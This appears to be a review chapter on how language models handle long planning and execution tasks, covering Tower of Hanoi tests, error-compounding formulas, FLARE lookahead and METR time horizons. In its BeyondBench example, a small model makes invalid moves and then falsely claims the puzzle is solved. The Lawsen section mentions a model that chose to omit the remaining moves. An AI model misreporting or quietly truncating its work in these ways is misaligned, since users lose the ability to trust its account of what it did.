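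An alternative is to give the search to a planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness in which a language model translates a description in ordinary language into a formal task. A classical planner then looks for a plan, and the model uses the error messages to correct its translation. On Blocksworld with misleading names, GPT-5.4 solved 33.3% of problems alone and 100% with the planner. Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% either way.

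GPT-5.4 alone scored strangely low, averaging about 28% across four PlanBench tests, while the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. Perhaps the two models did different amounts of reasoning before they answered. The scores are also less reliable than a validator's, because GPT-5-mini judged whether the plans were correct. When La Malfa and colleagues repeated the judging on the same GPT-5.4 answers, the score for a single test varied by up to 12 points.

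The planner also helped GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training, raising its score on the floor-painting tasks from zero to 43.7%. GPT-4o scored zero on the sandwich tasks with or without the planner, so adding one doesn't always help. Where scores rose, the improvement came from the harness.

However, a planner needs a complete and correct description of the task. For the traveller's flight, that would include the fares, baggage fees and conditions on the discount code. If the airline's site rejects the code without an explanation, the agent has to find the missing rule before any planner can use it.

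## Carrying out a plan that is already given

A model with a correct plan can still fail a formal planning test if it makes one mistake while writing out the actions. Researchers have tried to separate planning from execution by giving models the plan and checking whether they can follow it.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player moves all the others to the spare peg, then moves the largest, then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so $n$ disks take at least $2^n - 1$ moves. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

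In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. They compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked the moves in order, and one illegal move failed the attempt.

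On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on larger ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. With thinking turned on, Claude was almost perfect at five disks and began to fail at eight. The reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which these models failed, although they had plenty of tokens left.

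The researchers then put the solution procedure into the prompt, as a short program in ordinary words. Accuracy did not improve, and the models failed at about the same problem size as before. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a limit on the models' ability to follow logical steps. The result is also good evidence that finding a plan was not the main obstacle. The procedure is in many programming textbooks, so the prompt probably gave the models no new information.

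To answer the objection that models had memorised the Hanoi procedure, the researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces on a line have to swap sides. The result was similar, but the procedure in that prompt was a search, in which the model tries each legal move and backs up when stuck. A model following it still has to find the solution, so the second experiment did not really supply a plan.

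*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of how such attempts fail. Qwen3-4B, a small model running without its thinking mode, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It listed invalid moves for another 40 steps and stopped at move 63, although the puzzle needs 127. Its output ended with the claim that all the disks had reached the last peg.

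### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to Lawsen. He argued that long solutions run into output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within a 64,000-token limit, but a 13-disk solution does not. He conceded that most models failed well before that point, and suggested that they stopped before the limit forced them to. In one replication, a model had written that it would leave out the remaining moves to keep its answer short.

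In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues responded by dropping puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointing out that models usually made an illegal move long before they reached the output limit. With eight disks, the first error came around move 40 or 50 of 255. So neither output limits nor a decision to cut the list of moves short explains most of these failures.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of output length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. The experiment was small, with ten attempts per size, and the format adds a difficulty, because a model that starts in the middle of the puzzle has to work out which part of the procedure comes next.

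Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of listing its 32,767 moves. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models know the procedure, but not that they can carry it out themselves or that they could have worked it out, since they could have copied the program from memory.

His most damaging point was that the researchers had counted models as failing on unsolvable cases of River Crossing, another of the four puzzles. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The revised version leaves those cases out. Shojaee and colleagues replied that most models failed even with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

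That failure looks like a planning problem, since 11 crossings leave little room for errors to build up. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the small puzzles easily in later tests by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, and with a boat for four it took 100 pairs across in about 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how hard a plan is to find.

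### The horizon formula

Much of the apparent collapse on the Tower of Hanoi follows from the compounding rule, by which a model with step accuracy $p$ completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Sinha and colleagues turn the rule around to find the horizon length $H$, the number of steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms of both sides gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, so

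$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |

When step accuracy $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly $0.693/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The same improvement in step accuracy therefore adds far more steps when a model is already reliable. Going from 99.0% to 99.1% adds about 8 steps, while going from 99.8% to 99.9% adds about 347. A developer could keep doubling the horizon with ever smaller gains in step accuracy.

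In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks. If its error rate were constant, it would get about 99.3% of steps right, and the formula would predict the following:

| Disks | Moves | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
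| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

At nine disks, a model with a 3% chance of success would fail all 25 attempts about 43% of the time, and R1 did fail all 25. The chance of a correct move is the same in every row, but a chart of these figures shows a model that can solve the puzzle with up to seven disks and then suddenly can't.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out an explanation of this kind. They ran R1 again with no randomness in its choice of tokens, and it failed slightly earlier, at eight disks, so random sampling was not the main cause. But a model can make mistakes without any randomness, and those mistakes compound in the same way. The early first errors are also consistent with compounding. With a step accuracy of 99%, half of all first errors come within 69 moves, however long the puzzle is.

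Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with twelve, which doesn't fit a constant error rate. The first 50 moves of the larger puzzle's solution should be no harder to follow, so something about the puzzle's size must have made the model less reliable. The drop in reasoning length may partly explain this.

### Whether errors must compound

In a debate at New York University in March 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic. He argued that if every token has some chance of taking the answer off course, the chance that a long answer is correct shrinks towards zero. On one slide, he called language models that write one token after another "doomed".

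Sinha and colleagues point out that LeCun's argument and the horizon formula both assume that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Under those assumptions, LeCun is right that every model fails eventually, but how soon depends on the error rate. A model that averages one error in 100 steps has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At one error in a million, that rises to 693,000 steps, which is more than most jobs need.

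Error correction weakens the argument further, since a model that repairs nine out of ten of its errors before they do harm has a horizon about ten times as long as one that repairs none. Reasoning models sometimes write that a step was wrong and go back, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did in its "aha moment", so a wrong token in a chain of thought need not ruin the answer.

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, makes a newer version of the argument. Liao defines a model's decision advantage $\rho$ as the probability it gives to the correct conclusion minus the probability it gives to the opposite, and derives the bound

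$$\rho(L) \le \rho_0\, e^{-\gamma L}$$

for a chain of $L$ steps, where $\rho_0$ is the advantage at the start and $\gamma$ is the rate of decay. The proof assumes that every step shrinks the difference between a correct and an incorrect line of reasoning by at least a fixed proportion. Exponential decay follows immediately from that, so nearly all of the argument rests on the assumption, which Liao does not derive. The theorem also excludes backtracking and outside checks. It is best read as a reason to break long work into shorter stretches with a check between them, which is also what Liao recommends.

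### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On every turn the researchers name a word, and the model must look up its value and add it to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the total after both is 57. The named words serve as the plan because they specify exactly what the model should do next.

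They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

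Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on the first turn. The prompt supplied the knowledge and the plan, so the larger models can't have done better by knowing more or planning better. The horizon grew with each increase in size and showed no sign of a threshold, although neither model family had more than four sizes.

The researchers also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up values and at adding two numbers, even over many turns. They did slightly worse when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and worse still when they also had to look up each number. The difficulty seems to be updating the total while doing something else.

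### How errors lead to more errors

Accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous answer, even if that answer was wrong, so carrying a wrong total forward does not explain the drop.

The text might have become too long for the model to handle, or the model's earlier mistakes might have made new ones more likely. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

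Even with no errors in the history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 stayed almost perfect. But all of these models, including the largest, became less accurate as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A likely cause is pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of wrong sums usually continues with more of them.

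Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely one. Another possible reason is that the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they start each turn afresh. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it covers only one family of reasoning models.

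Prompting Gemma3 models to write a chain of thought did not stop them from copying their earlier errors. Asking models to check their previous total helped Gemma3 until the extra text filled the available space, but it hardly changed Qwen3's results. Removing old turns from the conversation worked better, but this is safe only if the latest total contains everything the model needs.

Self-conditioning may also affect agents on more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed attempts and judged that something like it appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on a set of household tasks in text form. These estimates are rough because it is hard to say which step of such a task was wrong. But they suggest one way reasoning training could make agents more autonomous without improving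 their plans, since an agent that ignores its earlier mistakes needs a person to step in less often.

### Why writing out the steps helps

Sinha and colleagues next gave models the whole list of words at once and measured the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, no model managed more than six words, not even Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Reasoning models did far better. The last column applies the horizon formula to their results.

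| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5's list is 18 times as long as Gemini's, but their step accuracy differs by less than 0.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words without a chain of thought, while R1, a later release of the same size built on the same base model, managed more than 100. Part of that improvement comes from the chain of thought itself, because ordinary models also improved a great deal when the prompt let them write one.

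A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations can depend on one another. When the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input for another pass through the layers. A model that writes 1,000 tokens makes 1,000 passes, and each can build on the last. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that intermediate tokens let a transformer solve sequential problems that it could not otherwise solve.

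The proof shows what some transformer with suitable parameters can do. It doesn't guarantee that a trained model will get each step right. A chain of thought removes the limit on the number of dependent steps, but the model can still make a mistake at each one.

Adding up a list doesn't require this. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so a network could in theory look up all the values at once and combine them in a fixed number of layers. Sinha and colleagues therefore also asked models to multiply a chain of 2×2 matrices, where order does matter. Most theorists believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for such chains of every length. The models could not multiply even two matrices without a chain of thought, but could multiply many more with one. So written steps also help with sequential work, although the figures for long sums probably overstate how much sequential work a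 model can do.

### A limit of about 20 to 30 steps

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reaches a much less favourable conclusion about long chains of thought. In the main test, a model must put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. For example, to turn C A B into A B C, the model swaps C with A and then C with B. The longest problems need 60 swaps.

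GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model but wrote a chain of thought here, solved 78% of problems that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. A constant error rate that gives 78% at 10 swaps would give 47% at 30 and 29% at 50, so the model must have become less reliable as it went on. The researchers describe the error rate at step $d$ as

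$$\varepsilon(d) = \varepsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the error rate at the start and $\gamma/L_{\text{eff}}$ is the amount it rises with each step. For GPT-4o, the fitted values are 2% and 0.1 percentage points, so the error rate is 3% at step 10 and 7% at step 50. Accuracy falls to half at about 22 swaps. Across all twelve models they tested, the halfway point lies between 19 and 31 swaps. It is 27 for Claude Opus 4.5, the newest of them, and 31 for the reasoning model o3-mini.

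They attribute this to the way transformers use earlier text. As the chain grows, attention spreads over more tokens, which makes the current state harder to pick out. In the open models they examined, attention did spread out more, and accuracy fell along with it. But both change as the chain gets longer, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. They estimate that this spreading accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors.

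They also argue that training can't remove the limit. Telling models to reason for longer raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 correct solutions, each the shortest possible, raised it by 0.9 points. One small model and 5,000 examples are weak evidence of a permanent ceiling, as the researchers acknowledge. Larger models from the same two families did better, with a halfway point of 28 swaps instead of 19 or 20.

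### Why the two results differ

The choice of models does not by itself explain the difference between 2,176 steps and about 30. Guo, Wu and Yiu did not test GPT-5, but DeepSeek-R1 took both tests as well as the Tower of Hanoi, and its results differ just as clearly.

| Task | DeepSeek-R1's result | Errors per step, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | more than 100 steps at 80% success | under 0.22% |
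| Tower of Hanoi | 18% success at 255 moves | 0.67% |
| Reordering by swaps | 50% success at 29 swaps | 2.4% |

The same model makes more than ten times as many errors per step when reordering a row as when adding up a list, so the error rate must depend heavily on the type of task.

One difference between adding numbers and tracking swaps is that a model can split a sum in any way. It can add the first ten numbers, then the next ten, and combine the results at the end. After a series of swaps, each item's position depends on all the earlier swaps that involved it, and a model that misplaces one item will make wrong swaps later. The Tower of Hanoi is easier than it looks in this respect, because the move number is enough to determine which disk moves and where it goes. A model that has learned this pattern doesn't need to track the whole position.

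The running sum also supplies the plan, whereas in the swapping puzzle the model has to choose the swaps itself, so a failure could be a failure of planning. But the planning is fairly simple. Bubble sort, which beginners in programming often learn first, solves every such puzzle in the fewest possible swaps. A model that knew the method and carried it out reliably would not fail at 30. Guo, Wu and Yiu attribute 35% of failures to wrong positions and another 27% to wrongly applied swaps, and both sound like errors of execution.

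A limit of 20 to 30 steps can't apply to all exact work. Some models in Corrêa and colleagues' tests produced valid plans of more than 500 actions, and R1 itself sometimes completed 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi. Neither test covers models released in 2026, so it isn't clear how much the best systems still struggle with the swapping puzzle.

### Getting around execution errors

When Guo, Wu and Yiu gave the models a program that solves the swapping puzzle, accuracy on problems of more than 20 swaps rose from 17–42% to 76–94%. The remaining failures came from mistakes in passing the problem to the program or copying its answer. The program both finds the swaps and applies them, so this result doesn't show whether the models had found it difficult to find the swaps or to apply them.

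A harness can also make execution more reliable while the model still does each step. In one method tested in *LEAD* (2026), the model receives only the current position, makes one move, and starts again with an empty history. It never sees its earlier mistakes, so self-conditioning can't occur. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) combines several such methods to complete the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. An unaided model would have to average no more than one error in about 1.5 million moves to have a 50% chance of doing the same.

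Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools in their tests because they wanted to measure reasoning, not just correct answers. That is reasonable for their purpose, though a model that writes a program to list the moves has also finished the job without human help. But these harnesses were designed for puzzles in which a few numbers describe the whole position. An agent repairing a large piece of software would first have to decide which facts to carry from one step to the next, and if it left out an important one, starting afresh at each step would make things worse.

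## Sokoban and other tests where step-by-step reasoning fails to plan

Several studies from 2026 report that models that handle each step of a problem well often can't choose a good sequence of steps. Such a failure counts against the claim that reasoning is sufficient for planning only if the model reasons well by some other measure and fails because of its plan. Few of the results below meet both conditions.

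### A corridor with one box

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removed nearly all of this difficulty. Its puzzles are corridors one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. In a corridor of ten squares, the solution is to move right eight times. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, and each appeared in four orientations, for a total of 80 maps. The models saw the rules and one solved example, then had to write out every move. An answer counted only if it matched the correct sequence exactly.

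The researchers tested the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B and GPT-5-mini. (They list the last as GPT-5 in their description of the method but as GPT-5-mini in their charts.) All three got worse once the solution took more than about 25 moves, and they failed almost completely in the longest corridors. Unlike the models in Shojaee and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi tests, they kept writing more as the puzzles grew. In many runs on long corridors, they repeated the same move or thought until they hit the 32,768-token limit.

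Monti and colleagues think the models mainly lost count. They apply the compounding rule, with a fixed chance of miscounting at each square. Under that rule, accuracy would fall from the start, but they describe a plateau followed by a rapid drop, so the models probably miscount more often per square in longer corridors.

If the models fail because they miscount, the benchmark is a poor test of planning. The only sensible plan in a corridor is to push the box until it reaches the goal, and a model can follow this plan and still write 46 moves instead of 48. Some answers put the player on the goal square. Monti and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had lost track of the rules, but one extra move would produce the same result, because they calculated the player's final position from the moves alone, ignoring the box.

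Their experiment with planning tools supports the same conclusion. GPT-5-mini translated each map into a formal description, and a conventional planner then found the moves. The other models they tried, including R1, could not use the tools reliably. With the planner, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell more slowly as corridors got longer, but the overall gain was modest. Only seven of the 320 runs failed because of a syntax error. In many others, the description was valid but did not match the real map, so the planner's solution did not reach the goal.

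Outside planning software helped much more on ordinary Sokoban, where finding the moves is hard. Monti and colleagues cite earlier tests in which OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10–12% of puzzles alone and about 43% with the software. In their preprint, they suggested that models have "inherent architectural limitations", but in the published abstract they instead mention counting and simple state tracking, which fits their evidence better.

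### How the best-looking step leads to a dead end

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning and planning are different abilities. They describe a reasoning agent as one that gives each available action $a$ a score $\hat{u}(s,a)$ for how good it looks in the current state $s$, and then takes the action with the highest score:

$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\, \hat{u}(s,a)$$

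Suppose a traveller to Lisbon has to change planes, and an agent buys the tickets one at a time, judging each by its price. This is called a greedy policy.

| First flight | Price | Onward flight to Lisbon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Madrid | €30 | Full | Stranded in Madrid |
| To Porto | €60 | €40 | In Lisbon for €100 |

The greedy agent buys the ticket to Madrid because it is cheaper, and the traveller gets stuck. An agent that checks the second flight before buying the first books the route through Porto.

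The proof by Wang and colleagues uses the same tree. The action with the higher score leads nowhere, while the other leads to a reward of $M$ one step later. $M$ can be any size, so there is no limit to how much a greedy agent can lose.

A common remedy is beam search, which keeps several of the best-looking partial plans instead of one. It can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent keeps the three cheapest first flights. If four flights to dead ends cost less than the one to Porto, it drops Porto before looking at any onward flight.

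Looking ahead also has limits. For an agent that adds up the rewards of only the next $k$ steps in a task of $H$ steps, Wang and colleagues construct cases where the loss is at least

$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor\frac{H-1}{k+1}\right\rfloor$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step. In a 21-step task, an agent that looks three steps ahead can miss five such rewards.

All of these results assume that the score ignores later consequences. If the score for each first flight reflected the whole trip, Porto would rank first and the greedy agent would choose correctly. The proofs therefore don't establish whether language models plan badly. That depends on whether a model considers later steps when it judges the next one, which only experiments can determine.

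### Looking ahead with FLARE

Wang and colleagues designed FLARE, a method that forces a model to consider later steps. For the Lisbon trip, the model would first propose a few flights. FLARE would then simulate trips starting with each one, by default three steps deep. It would simulate more trips from flights that had led to good results or that it had rarely tried.

Next, the model compares the simulated trips and scores each one as a whole. FLARE passes these scores back to the earlier steps, so the value of the Porto ticket becomes the average score of the trips that used it. The agent buys only the first ticket of the best option, then repeats the search from Porto. If a cheaper onward flight has appeared by then, the agent can still take it.

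The main tests used knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. To find where the director of *Casablanca* was born, an agent follows one link from the film to Michael Curtiz and another from him to Budapest. Each question came with a section of the graph that contained a correct path. The researchers used three sets of questions and two existing harnesses, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

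| Questions and harness | Llama-8B, greedy | Llama-8B, FLARE | GPT-4o, greedy | GPT-4o, FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ, Think-on-Graph | 46.9 | 58.1 | 58.2 | 73.6 |
| CWQ, Plan-on-Graph | 65.8 | 73.9 | 68.6 | 78.8 |
| WebQSP, Think-on-Graph | 73.8 | 85.6 | 78.3 | 90.4 |
| WebQSP, Plan-on-Graph | 79.8 | 90.7 | 80.1 | 93.9 |
| GrailQA, Think-on-Graph | 71.7 | 80.9 | 79.1 | 86.7 |
| GrailQA, Plan-on-Graph | 73.1 | 89.6 | 79.2 | 92.0 |

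Llama-8B with FLARE beat greedy GPT-4o in five of the six comparisons and almost tied it in the other. The choice of harness mattered about as much as FLARE. On CWQ, moving greedy Llama-8B from Think-on-Graph to Plan-on-Graph added 18.9 points, more than FLARE added in either harness.

The researchers also set traps, which were first steps that scored highest but led to a worse result. The greedy agent chose these steps 55.6% of the time and FLARE 17.8%. After its first mistake, the greedy agent recovered in 5.4% of cases and FLARE in 29.7%. When the researchers forced every agent to take the correct first step, the differences between the strategies disappeared. This is good evidence that short-sighted first choices caused most of the greedy agent's extra failures.

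FLARE uses more computation per decision, but that alone doesn't explain its advantage, because the greedy agent hardly improved when given a larger token budget.

None of the models in these comparisons is a reasoning model, though. They were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The experiment shows that ordinary chat models choose short-sightedly when a harness prompts them for one step at a time, but it didn't test whether a strong reasoning model would do the same.

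### Long problems made of manageable steps

The benchmark *LongCoT*, which Motwani and colleagues published in 2026, tests much stronger models. It contains 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short prompt and an answer that a program can check, but solving it takes many interdependent steps and tens or hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens. Leading models can manage each step on its own, but at release GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 9.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.1%.

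Since each step is manageable, the researchers attribute the failures to long-horizon reasoning, which includes planning and managing a long chain of thought. But at 99% accuracy per step, compounding errors alone would cut the success rate to about 10% after 230 steps, so the low scores don't show that the models planned badly.

Later experiments used LongCoT-mini, a set of 500 easier problems on which GPT-5.2 had scored 38.7%. Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, put the same model in a recursive language model, a harness that lets it write and run code and hand parts of the problem to copies of itself.

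| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 in the recursive harness |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% |
| All | 38.7% | 50.6% |

In chess and logic, the model could write a program to search for the answer, so its gains there don't show that it reasoned better. In mathematics and computer science, it often tried brute force and ran out of time. It also rarely checked the answers its copies sent back.

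Zhang and Khattab then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, read the failed attempts and write a page of advice. It included an explanation of how the problems fit together, an invented example and a warning against brute force. With this advice, the overall score rose to 65.6%. This shows that GPT-5.2 was capable of much more than its original score reflected, though part of the gain may be specific to this benchmark, because the advice came from attempts at the same problems. Zhang also built the harness, so an independent test would be useful.

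Without the harness, similar advice did not help GPT-5.2 and generally made it worse, even after more attempts to improve the wording. Zhang and Khattab think the model understood how to divide the problem but couldn't keep track of the parts in a single chain of thought. If they're right, the remaining difficulty was carrying out the plan.

### Whether long reasoning fails the same way twice

A greedy agent that always gives the same scores will fall into the same trap every time. A model that loses its place in a long calculation may fail differently on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are by dividing the error into two parts:

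$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and a model answers many times. With squared error, three response patterns give these results:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
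|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Each option 25% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 70% of the time, the others 10% each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |

The model in the last row is the most accurate and also the most incoherent. Incoherence here measures how much a model's mistakes vary, not how many it makes.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tests included science questions, general knowledge and software bugs. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions tend to take longer, so they also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was still more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

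That comparison controls for question difficulty, but it doesn't show that length causes the inconsistency. An attempt may become long because the model has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so merely allowing more reasoning doesn't seem harmful.

Averaging several answers also helped. With o4-mini on science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias did not change. An agent can't use this method for irreversible actions, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

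In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger ones made smaller errors, and their bias fell faster than their variance. This means they learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow a long path there reliably.

These results suggest that reasoning models often fail on long problems because they are unreliable rather than because of one tempting wrong step. But the evidence is indirect, because the tests weren't designed to include tempting wrong steps, and a model could take a different one on each attempt.

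Newer models also do worse when their reasoning is long. *AbductionBench* (2026) tests abductive reasoning, or finding the best explanation for some observations. On its longest prompts, GPT-5.6-Luna got 27.5% right when it answered directly, 85.8% when its chain of thought had three or four steps, and only 33.3% with eight steps. The extra steps may not have caused the errors, since harder cases also lead to longer chains.

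### Lookahead inside a chain of thought

A reasoning model can look ahead without an outside program running the search, although Wang and colleagues treat reasoning as greedy by definition. It can consider several actions, imagine what each would lead to, and go back before it chooses. In the flight example, it could write that Madrid is cheaper, notice that the onward flight is full, and switch to Porto before buying anything. Reinforcement learning could encourage this by rewarding chains of thought that end in success.

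Wang and colleagues' own results give this objection some support. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, FLARE raised an ordinary prompted agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE. They classify this agent as having partial lookahead and consider it inferior in principle because it does not explicitly compare alternative futures while it works, but its success rate was only 0.4 points lower.

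Reasoning models seem to have some ability to look ahead, but not enough to plan reliably. In Corrêa and colleagues' formal planning tests, GPT-5 solved a third of the ordinary Sokoban tasks. A push that looks best at the time can easily make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable, so this result also suggests that the models aren't merely greedy.

Training may not improve planning efficiently. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) points out that one long chain of thought has to both plan and execute. The chain may run to thousands of tokens before the model receives a single reward, and the first error can occur almost anywhere in it. As in R1-Zero's training, one mistake loses the whole reward, so the model may learn to avoid a good plan because it carried the plan out badly.

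The age of the models also limits what these studies can show. The FLARE comparisons used chat models from 2024. The corridor tests used reasoning models from 2025, and Hägele and colleagues' commercial models also date from that year. The full LongCoT scores are more recent, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 by March 2026. GPT-5.4 scores about nine points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, on the capabilities index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

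A more informative experiment would add FLARE to a current reasoning model and test it on problems with traps. If the model already looks ahead well, FLARE should help little. If FLARE helped a lot, and the model's mistakes were bad choices rather than slips in counting or copying, that would be much stronger evidence that good reasoning is not sufficient for planning.

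## METR's time horizon: how long a task models can finish

Counting steps works for puzzles, where everyone agrees on what a move is, but it works badly for fixing a bug or cleaning up a dataset, because one engineer may count one step where another counts ten. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, therefore measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. Its chart is probably the best-known evidence that AI systems can work alone for increasingly long stretches. The chart spans the years in which reasoning models arrived, so it offers a rough test of whether they explain the increase.

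### From human hours to a model's horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. Here are five of the tasks.

| Time for a skilled person | Task |
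|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between formats, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster |

To time the tasks, the researchers collected over 800 attempts by professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

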